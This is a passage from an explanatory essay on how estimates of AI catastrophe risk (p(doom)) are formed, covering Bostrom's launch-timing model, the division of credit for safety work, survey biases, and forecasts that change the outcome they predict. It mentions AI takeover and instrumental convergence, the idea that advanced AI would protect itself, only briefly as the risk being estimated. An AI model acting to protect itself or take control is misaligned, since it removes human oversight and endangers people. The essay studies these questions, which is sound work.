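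It would be a mistake to adjust the risks for the agreement but not the dates. Averaged over futures with and without an agreement, her risk for late AGI is 22.3%. Combining this with Halstead's original dates gives 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 22.3% = 35.9%, which is too low for a world without a slowdown and too high for her actual beliefs. The error is under 3 points here, but would be nearly 9 if she thought the agreement was 50% likely.

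She can avoid the problem by starting with coordination and choosing a separate set of dates for each level of it. This is valid because the factors in the probability formula can go in any order. Lifland did something similar for AI 2040 when he gave each plan its own takeoff length and risk. The AI Futures Project's model now also simulates the leading company's training run, so the group can estimate how much a policy of cutting the computing power available for AI development would delay each milestone.

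Safety work can also affect timelines. Halstead thinks poor alignment might become the main obstacle to an automated coder, since companies get less use out of AI they can't rely on. If so, better alignment work would bring AGI closer, and a forecaster who expects a lot of this work should not also assume that it will have many extra years to succeed.

### Bostrom's model of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a formal model of how long to wait before launching superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else.

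In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, so the yearly death rate m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. A successful launch leads to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which lowers the death rate to m₁ = 1/1,400 and gives people an average of 1,400 more years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. On these assumptions, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if the chance of a failed launch is below about 97%.

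Waiting makes a launch safer. If the risk today is p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r measures the speed of safety progress. Expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

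t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success, a loss that is also worth 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only about eight months.

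With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) = 18.6%,

which does not depend on where it started. So if a breakthrough halved the starting risk from 50% to 25%, someone following the model would launch after 2.8 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would still be 18.6%. All the benefit of the breakthrough would go into an earlier date. A forecaster who lowered her risk figure because of the breakthrough, but left her dates alone, would be too optimistic.

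In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier timing model, Binder (2021) similarly warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. In the model, selfish people who value their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

The advice depends heavily on whose interests count. Haggstrom, a mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out future generations and measures people's well-being instead of their preferences. Many people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch.

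Bostrom replied to similar objections in the comments under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that the interests of living people may form part of a more plausible view, and that he does not claim they are all that matters. Another reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, which lengthened the eight-month wait to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give very different risk figures because they expect decision-makers to have different values.

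The same reader worried that people who ran the model again a year later would get the same wait, so the advice might never lead to a launch. But the wait does get shorter if safety work keeps its assumed pace. With a starting risk of 50%, the risk after one year is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years, exactly one year less. If safety work stalled, the launch date could keep moving back.

A more serious weakness for anyone estimating risk is that r stays the same whatever causes the delay. The model has no separate variables for effort or coordination, so a year spent stuck on a technical problem reduces the risk as much as a year spent testing under a treaty. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can directly set the date and that the cause of a delay matters. A government ban that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, and an international ban could last far too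 long. Badly designed rules might produce paperwork but no safety progress, in which case r would be zero and waiting would leave the risk from AI unchanged.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once AGI exists and researchers can study it directly, then slows as they run out of easier problems. He therefore favours moving fast towards AGI and pausing just before full deployment, often for months or a few years. If safety work removed 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI and 50% in the first year after it, five extra years beforehand would lower a 50% risk to 38.7%, while one year afterwards would lower it to 25%. Anyone who expects such a pause should therefore worry less about an early AGI. But the case for hurrying depends on the pause happening, and a company in a close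 race may be unable to stop.

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but they can test it. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. An outsider who saw the developers still waiting might reasonably become more worried, even though every month of waiting made the system safer.

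## Do the figures forecast the researchers' own success?

In Bostrom's model, safety work lowers the risk at a certain rate, and the forecaster only has to estimate that rate. But many of the people who publish p(doom) figures also do some of the safety work, so their all-things-considered estimates are partly forecasts of what their own field will achieve. The endogeneity problem is that the outcome depends partly on the people forecasting it. At the extreme, a moderate figure would be little more than the field's opinion of its own prospects.

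How close the truth is to that extreme depends on how much of the reduction in risk researchers expect to come from themselves, the rest of their field, AI companies, governments and AI systems. No researcher seems to have published a full breakdown, but several have estimated or described parts of one.

### Dividing the credit

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano gave rough estimates of what the field and a single researcher could achieve, though he said all his numbers were made up. He guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation, and that this might fall to 5% if researchers came to understand the problem really well. He thought one extra person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000), which he considered a good deal.

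On these numbers, the field could remove half of the risk, but one researcher's work would hardly affect the total. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes a 2021 survey that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues. He asked how likely it was that the future would lose most of its potential value because people had done too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 20%. When he asked about the same loss from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the median was 30%. These answers suggest that respondents thought enough technical research would prevent much of the danger, though the question put no limit on how much would be enough.

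These answers describe what research could achieve, but a forecast has to account for its actual contribution, about which Christiano was much less positive. In 2023 a reader asked how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day and nobody replaced them. Christiano didn't give a number, but replied that his predictions were "not very related" to any alignment research then under way.

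This is good evidence against the extreme version of the endogeneity problem. Christiano thought that everyone's efforts together would cut the risk of takeover by human-built AI from 50% to 15%. If the research of 2023 contributed little to that reduction, most of the reduction had to come from other people's efforts or from research that nobody had started yet. Some of that later research would still come from his own field, so his answer doesn't remove the problem entirely.

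Rohin Shah expects companies to do much of the safety work. He told Wiblin that company safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on the technical side of making AI safe. In an earlier newsletter, Shah summarised interviews with four relatively optimistic researchers, including himself, who tended to expect ordinary machine-learning researchers to try to fix safety problems. He thought pessimists might disagree because they expected those researchers to apply patches that would fail on more powerful systems.

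But the companies are hard to separate from the field. Shah works at a company, and Christiano said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he had spent a long time at OpenAI largely to help get its alignment work going. He thought company teams would be important even if alignment needed big new ideas, because they would test those ideas and eventually adopt them.

Separating people's work from AI's is just as hard, because people would first have to align the AI systems that Shah hopes will help align later ones. If those systems then lowered the risk by 20 percentage points, someone could credit the whole reduction either to AI or to the researchers who made it trustworthy.

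Suppose researchers invent a safety technique and companies put it into use, and together they lower the risk from 50% to 30%. If either group had done nothing, the risk would have stayed at 50%, so each can claim the full 20-point reduction, and their claims add up to 40 points.

Now suppose either group could have solved the problem alone. Without one, the other would still have lowered the risk to 30%, so neither can claim that its work made a difference.

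Game theorists often divide credit by the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. This gives each group 10 points in both cases. The shares now add up correctly, but they no longer show what would happen if one group stopped work. The risk would rise by 20 points in the first case and not at all in the second.

In a 2019 interview, Christiano listed several "saving throws", or separate chances to avoid disaster: the problem might not exist, ordinary effort might solve it, researchers might work out a solution on paper, or people might refuse to build dangerous AI. Strength in one area could make up for weakness in another, as when a partial solution on paper makes the practical work easier. But he also said that a civilisation too incompetent to solve the problem would probably be bad at agreeing not to build the AI.

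### Total and marginal effects

A researcher deciding whether to continue needs to know her marginal effect rather than her share of the credit. Her marginal effect is how much the risk would change if she stopped and everyone else carried on, and it can be tiny even when the field's total effect is large.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if nobody works on safety, and that 100 research teams each remove 0.3 percentage points. The risk is then

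50% − 100 × 0.3% = 20%.

If one team leaves, the risk rises only to 20.3%. But if every team takes the 20% as a sign that the problem is under control and stops work, the risk goes back to 50%.

Safety work may be what keeps a risk figure moderate, so a moderate figure doesn't show that further work is unnecessary. Similarly, a city may have few deaths from fire because it has a good fire brigade, and that is not a reason to close the brigade. A moderate figure also doesn't show that the 101st team would be a poor investment. If that team also cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the team would save 24 million lives in expectation.

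Later teams may well achieve less than earlier ones. If each of the 100 teams removes the same share of the remaining risk, that share has to be about 0.9% to get from 50% to 20%. The first team then lowers the risk by 0.46 percentage points and the last by 0.18, so dividing the total reduction by the number of teams would overstate what the next team could add.

The marginal effect of safety work may also change over time. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the four people whose interviews Shah summarised, thought it was worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to AI risk, but not worth a large effort yet. He expected work to be much more effective once the problem was clear or researchers had a particular design to study. Someone can therefore think that safety work will eventually matter a great deal and that most of today's work is wasted. A high figure also doesn't show that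 more work would help, because a person who puts the risk at 95% may think that nothing anyone does could change it.

### Can you predict your own choices?

If a researcher's estimate includes her own future work, she has to predict her own actions, some of which may still be up to her. The philosopher Stephen White gives an example of this problem in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020). A friend comes into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees he should use it for something better, such as repairs, but insists he is only predicting his behaviour and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend is avoiding responsibility by treating a decision as something to speculate about.

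Some philosophers go further and argue that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on betting. Suppose a researcher can stay in alignment or leave for another job, and prefers to stay. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she stays. Because the choice is hers, she can buy the ticket, stay and collect the money, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $100. If her betting odds match her probabilities, she must be certain that she will stay.

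But if she is certain she will stay, leaving is no longer a serious possibility and she has only one option. Rules for rational choice are supposed to identify the acceptable options among those available, so they would be of no use to her. Levi thinks this makes a theory of choice pointless, though he doesn't claim it is a contradiction. He avoids the problem by refusing to assign probabilities to options while someone is deciding among them. Wolfgang Spohn, another philosopher, argues that such probabilities are useless anyway, because the researcher should compare what would happen if she stayed with what would happen if she left, and her chance of staying doesn't affect that comparison.

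James Joyce, a decision theorist, replies in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. The ticket gives the researcher a new reason to stay, so the price she would pay for it doesn't reveal what she believed beforehand. Joyce thinks this shows only that her belief is hard to measure. He agrees with Spohn that she must never treat being likely to stay as a reason to stay. But he thinks beliefs about our own decisions help explain how we come to act. As she sees more reasons to stay, she becomes more confident that she will, and that confidence helps cause her to stay.

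Alan Hájek defends the same side in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He finds it odd that onlookers could give a probability to someone's choice when she could not, since she usually has better evidence about it than they do. He also points out that if people couldn't give probabilities to their own choices, they couldn't give them to anything that depended on those choices. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. He couldn't give a probability to her worrying. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher deciding whether to stay couldn't give a p(doom), because the risk depends slightly on her choice.

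Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while the board's flaps are turning. A detective who has just found new evidence may give up her old opinion of the butler before she reaches a new one. Someone making a decision is likewise between one settled view and the next.

Liu and Price (2019) argue in a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, that much of the dispute is about words. Others would use "partly formed intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's own decision. They also note that Joyce agrees with his opponents that someone who is still deciding may set aside the evidence about what she is likely to do. This freedom covers only the choice she is making now, so even Levi's side can allow her to predict what she will do next year or what other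 people will do.

### One member of a large field

The puzzle barely affects most researchers. In the example, each of the 100 teams can predict the other 99 teams' work in the ordinary way, because it doesn't decide what they do. Its own choice only affects whether the risk is 20% or 20.3%, so it can say that the risk is about 20% without assigning a probability to its own decision. Hájek's gap still carries over to the team's risk figure, but it is only 0.3 percentage points wide.

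The gap is wider for someone with more influence. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to keep funding 40 of the 100 teams, and those 40 would close without her money. The risk is 20% if she continues and 32% if she stops. If she published 20% as an all-things-considered estimate, she would be assuming a decision she hadn't yet made. She would do better to give both numbers and say which decision each one assumes. The leaders of a large AI company or a government are in the same position, and may control far more of the risk.

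Someone can also be wrong about how much is up to her. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has to win a place by lottery. The other can enter freely, but has kept only about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both, but Vavova thinks the second runner would be mistaken to treat her training like a lottery, because she chooses whether to keep it up. Her record is still useful for planning, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and choose a less stressful time to try.

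A single researcher has little control over whether alignment succeeds, as with the lottery, but the field as a whole has more, as with the training. If all 100 teams could agree on a binding plan, they shouldn't treat 20% as a fixed fact they could only bet on, since together they control 30 points of the risk. In practice, no meeting can commit the entire field, but large donors and company managers can commit parts of it.

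### Optimism about one's own work

Researchers who can coherently forecast their field's success may still do it badly. One relevant error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, and took about 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they thought most likely.

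If alignment research overran by the same proportion, a programme that researchers expected to finish in five years would take about eight. That could be too late if AGI arrived in six. But nobody has shown that alignment researchers make this mistake, and a thesis is far easier to plan than a solution to an unsolved problem.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimated their own completion times, an error known as the planning fallacy, but not other people's. Suppose one of 100 teams thinks it removes 0.6 percentage points of risk when it really removes 0.3. If the true risk is 20%, the team will estimate 19.7%, which hardly matters. But if it makes the same error about all 100 teams, thinking each removes 0.3 points when each removes only 0.15, the true risk is 35% when the team says 20%. The planning fallacy could therefore distort a risk figure badly if researchers think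 of the whole field as their own project, but that is conjecture.

Such forecasts rely on rough estimates of progress. *How hard a problem is alignment?* offers a guess, with large error bars, that the field might have done about 10% of the work. At 10%, the remaining work is nine times what researchers have already done, but at 5% it is 19 times.

Researchers might also become too optimistic by confusing the worlds where their work matters most with the worlds that are most likely. Christiano argued in 2019 that few things could each make the future 10% worse, because if many did, there would be little value left to lose. A reader of Shah's newsletter objected that this argument showed where value lies, not what is probable. Someone falling from a 90-storey building has the most to gain in the few cases where there is a net below, but that doesn't make a net likely. An alignment researcher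 may be sensible to plan for worlds where alignment is possible, but she should not consider those worlds more likely for that reason.

### Reasons to overstate the danger

Researchers may also have an interest in the problem seeming serious. Donors are more likely to fund work on a serious problem, and few people want to find that they have spent their careers on one that would have gone away without their work. This interest could plausibly bias risk figures, but no study seems to have measured by how much.

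There are some signs that researchers resist the incentive to justify their own work. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case against a large effort, although he noted that it more or less implied he shouldn't be doing safety research at all. People at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security slightly favoured spending less on preventing misaligned takeover, though nearly all of this preference came from those who expected AGI later. Employees of AI companies may instead have an interest in playing down the risk, since their shares could lose value if the public thought the products were dangerous.

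People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. In the comments under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader wondered why the answers to Bensinger's survey were so high. Another survey of researchers had a median of only 10%, even though it asked about any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which covers more outcomes than Bensinger's questions did. The reader suggested that Bensinger's respondents knew he was worried about AI and worked at a research institute known for its pessimism, which might have influenced them. The reader also suggested that people might give lower figures when their names are attached, and thought that several small effects, including chance, might together explain the gap, but none of this has been tested.

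### Who enters the field, and who answers

People who estimate AI risk for a living are a self-selected group. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% will often choose to work on something else, which would leave higher estimates among those who stay. Someone who thinks disaster is certain may see no point in technical research, which would remove some of the highest estimates too. The first effect is probably larger, because far more people are unworried than are certain of disaster. In his interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said his 10% was lower than the estimates of many people who care about AI risk but higher than those of almost everyone else.

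A survey of AI experts found a pattern that fits this. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as protecting themselves. Learning about these ideas may make people worried, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn about them, and we can't tell which from the survey.

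Non-response can further distort the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the large 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined, partly because some asked him to assume that people would eventually build machines that could outperform humans at every task.

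About 14% of those invited answered, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. Strictly, this shows only that between 7% and 93% of everyone invited would have done so. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but we can't tell from one researcher's refusal how far the views of the others who didn't answer differed from those of the people who did.

Even if every researcher answered, there would be fewer independent opinions than people, because researchers learn from one another. AI Impacts recorded Shah's 90% chance of avoiding extinction as his guess before he took other researchers' opinions into account. Most figures are published with no indication of whether they include that adjustment. If ten researchers all move their estimates towards the same respected colleague's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

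A survey could help separate selection from learning and self-interest by asking people for a risk estimate before they enter the field and again some years later. If newcomers already give high figures, selection explains at least part of the difference from outsiders. If their figures rise after they join, they may have learned something or adopted their colleagues' views. The survey could also include researchers who have left for unrelated jobs, because they know the arguments but no longer depend on the field for a living.

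## Does publishing a risk figure change the risk?

A researcher can change the risk of AI catastrophe through safety work, and might also change it by publishing an estimate of it. If a high estimate frightens governments into acting, the risk falls and the estimate ends up too high. If it convinces companies that powerful AI is close, they may hurry to build it first, which raises the risk.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) pointed out that a rumour of insolvency can ruin a bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound, but some depositors hear that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails.

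Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at first but makes people act in a way that brings it about. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating forecast, which changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. A researcher who publishes a high p(doom) as a warning presumably hopes it will be self-defeating.

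Forecasters are hard to judge when their forecasts change the outcome. Merton noted that after a self-fulfilling prophecy, the prophet can cite events as proof that he was right all along. By contrast, a researcher whose warning prevents a catastrophe looks like an alarmist.

### How a published forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could correctly forecast the economy in public, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe how Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, replied. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts, and Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog. They showed that at least one forecast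 remains correct after everyone has responded to it, provided the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Let p be the published figure for AI risk and R(p) the risk after people have reacted to it. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. The argument that a self-consistent forecast must exist has five steps.

1. Draw a square, with the published figure along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both running from 0% to 100%.
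2. Draw the diagonal from bottom left to top right. On this line, the published figure and the resulting risk are equal.
3. If someone publishes 0%, the resulting risk can't be lower than that, so the curve for R starts on or above the diagonal.
4. If someone publishes 100%, the resulting risk can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal.
5. Because the response is continuous, you can draw the curve without lifting your pencil. It must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is correct.

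This proves that a correct figure exists, but a forecaster may be unable to find it. She would have to know people's whole response to the figure, including how far they will believe her (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). The result may also fail in more complicated settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it rested on a very narrow class of data.

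### Three ways people might respond

Suppose a forecaster publishes a risk figure, works out what the risk becomes once people react to it, publishes the new figure, and keeps repeating the process. The table shows the results for three made-up ways people might react.

| Risk after people react to p | Figures from repeated revision | Self-consistent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − 0.4p | 50%, 30%, 38%, 34.8%, 36.1%, … | 35.7% |
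| 0.8 − 1.2p, but never below zero | 40%, 32%, 41.6%, 30.1%, 43.9%, … | 36.4% |
| 50% if p is below 40%, otherwise 10% | 50%, 10%, 50%, 10%, … | None |

In the first case, the self-consistent figure satisfies p = 0.5 − 0.4p, so p = 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or 35.7%. Each revision is on the opposite side of this figure from the previous one and 0.4 times as far away, so the revisions soon settle close to it.

The second response also has a self-consistent figure near 36%, but people react more strongly, so each revision overshoots that figure and misses it by 1.2 times as much as the one before. After 12 revisions the forecaster publishes about 69%, which frightens people so much that the risk drops to zero. From then on she alternates between 0% and 80%. She could avoid this by moving only halfway to the new risk each time, which would take her from 40% to 36% and then to 36.4%. If she knew the formula,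 she could also solve for the right figure and publish it at the start.

In the third case, governments act only if the published risk is at least 40%, and their action cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. Every published figure is therefore wrong, because any figure below 40% leaves the risk at 50% and any figure of 40% or more reduces it to 10%. The proof doesn't apply because the curve jumps across the diagonal at 40%.

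Real governments have no such exact and well-known threshold. Suppose the chance that they act rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 30% to certainty at 50%. If the forecaster publishes 36.7%, they have a one-in-three chance of acting, and the risk is

2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 10% = 36.7%.

Uncertainty about how governments will respond therefore restores a self-consistent figure.

### Learning from the reaction

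Machine-learning models can also change the outcomes they predict. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank may charge more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain such a model on the data its use produces. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data its own predictions help produce.

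Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the penalty for errors has a suitable mathematical shape and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. When the forecast is one number and the penalty is the square of the error, retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by less than one point. The first response in the table meets this condition, with a change of 0.4 points, but the second does not. They also proved that retraining can fail to converge when any one of their conditions is missing, and gave an example with a threshold, much like the third response, in which no stable prediction exists.

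*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* shows that these conditions aren't needed for a broad class of learning methods, those that perform nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. These methods still can't find a single correct figure where none exists, as in the third case.

A more basic difference from lending is that a researcher who publishes a p(doom) can't observe the risk that results. She can see some of the reaction, such as a new law or more funding, whereas a bank finds out who defaults and can train its next model on that data. Findings about retraining therefore give little reason to expect published p(doom) figures to settle on the right number.

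### Would a forecaster want to publish the correct figure?

A forecaster who knows the self-consistent figure may still have an incentive to publish another. Forecasting contests often use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to score best by stating their true beliefs. Squared error is one such rule, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that do affect the event. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it, which is the same as being self-consistent.

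For example, suppose the risk responds as in the first case, 0.5 − 0.4p, and the forecaster wants the lowest expected squared error. If she honestly publishes 35.7%, her expected error is 0.2296. If she publishes 38.9%, the risk falls to 34.4% and her expected error is 0.2278. Her figure is now about 4.5 points too high, but the lower risk makes the outcome a little easier to predict, which reduces her expected error by slightly more than the inaccuracy adds.

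With the 40% threshold, a forecaster gets the best score under the same rule by publishing exactly 40%, although the risk then falls to 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence "steering", to distinguish it from learning about the world as it is.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest figure, even when there is exactly one honest one. Apart from forecasts of 0% or 100%, the best-scoring figure is almost never honest if people's responses vary smoothly and no particular response is too likely. For events with two outcomes, a contest organiser who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a rule that makes the dishonesty as small as she likes. But the stakes have to vary enormously with the probability. She might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near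 one half.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. This would matter for a forecaster who gave separate probabilities for extinction, a takeover that people survive, and neither. The proofs assume that she knows exactly how people will respond to her forecast and cares only about her score.

*Forecasting with Feedback (2023)* finds that when a forecast influences policy and the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, the forecast that minimizes her expected squared error is unbiased. This result doesn't apply to the 35.7% example, because changing the probability of a yes-or-no event also changes how predictable it is.

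These incentives are probably weak for p(doom), since no contest could pay a researcher for correctly predicting human extinction. She may still care about her reputation, which could suffer if she predicted a high risk and nothing happened.

### How large the effect might be

The slopes of 0.4 and 1.2 in the examples are very large for one person's estimate. Suppose a well-known researcher raises her figure from 20% to 40%, and this persuades donors to fund one more safety team, which lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. The slope is then −0.3/20, or −0.015. At that rate, publishing 30% instead of 0% would lower the risk by less than half a point. A single researcher could reasonably ignore the effect of her own announcement, because she can't estimate the risk nearly that precisely.

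An official estimate might have a much larger effect, especially if a law required governments to act when the estimate rose above a set level. A shift in the whole field's estimates might also have a much larger effect. To judge how large these effects would be, we would need to know how people respond to the number itself, separately from the arguments, incidents or open letters that usually come with it.

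The closest evidence is an informal poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans said how likely they thought advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then answered again after each seeing one of eleven arguments. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

The argument that experts gave a substantial probability to extinction, such as 5%, was the least effective at raising people's estimates. Readers of the results suggested that 5% may have sounded reassuring, because people gave an average risk of 24% and a median of 11% before seeing any argument. If so, a figure that a researcher intends as a warning could reassure anyone who already expected a higher risk.

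We shouldn't rely too much on this poll. One argument was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people's answers to it looked much like their answers to the others. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The organisers also warned that they had not checked the data carefully for errors.

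A longer discussion seems to have more effect, at least on people who choose to attend one. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

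Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, so an audience member who came to expect strong new laws could have lowered her estimate of the overall risk without changing her answer. Most importantly, the event tested the effect of arguments and discussion rather than of a probability presented on its own.

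Some evidence from politics suggests that different kinds of numbers have different effects. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* explains how a poll can increase support for a policy by encouraging people to join the majority. In a national experiment, people who learned how much support a policy had in polls changed their own attitudes towards it, but people who learned its probability of passing did not. This result may not apply to AI, because a probability of catastrophe is more alarming than a probability that a bill will pass.

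People may also believe a warning without wanting to do more about it. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones won more support for regulation, partly by persuading people that regulation could work.

### From belief to money, careers and laws

The Harvard survey and the AI Impacts poll recorded what people said about the risk, but not whether they later donated money, changed jobs or lobbied a politician. Outside surveys, the effect of a stated probability is hard to isolate because people rarely give one without making other claims. Evan Hubinger's estimate, for example, came with a statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An official who became worried might have been reacting to the estimate, the statement, or the fact that both came from someone inside the company.

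Some prominent warnings contain no probability. Kestin and Soares quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with it. A warning can evidently attract wide support without a number, although a number might help.

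Kokotajlo lowered his estimate in 2023 partly because of how people had responded to warnings, so warnings in general do seem to affect p(doom). But those warnings included public statements by well-known scientists, so his change is weak evidence about the effect of published figures. Researchers could test that effect directly by showing different groups of donors the same argument with different probabilities, then comparing how much they gave.

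### When a warning makes the danger worse

Merton's examples include two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the arms they stockpile help cause the war. AI companies could end up in a similar race. A company that thinks AI will be extremely dangerous in careless hands has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and its rivals can reason the same way. A high p(doom) also implies that AI will be very powerful, which may attract investors more than it deters them.

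In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about AI for years. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is thin evidence, because it is one short post from someone with an interest in the story. The post also concerns years of writing about AGI, so we can't tell from it whether any stated probability made a difference.

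If racing were the main reaction to a published estimate p, the risk might be 0.2 + 0.5p. Publishing 20% would then produce a risk of 30%, publishing 30% would produce 35%, and repeated revisions would settle at 40%. A forecaster who published 40% would be right, but the risk would be twice the 20% that would have followed from publishing 0%.

Publishing a risk figure would lead some people to race to build AI and others to become more careful. These reactions could be large and still nearly cancel out, so a small overall effect on risk wouldn't show that people had ignored the figure.

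Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do is a tracker, while a donor who gives less when others give more is a hermit. In his model, a public forecast about a group of trackers can come true simply because they all believe it. But he assumes a very large number of people, each too small to affect the outcome alone, whereas a few companies and governments may decide how AI develops.

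### Honest belief or useful number?

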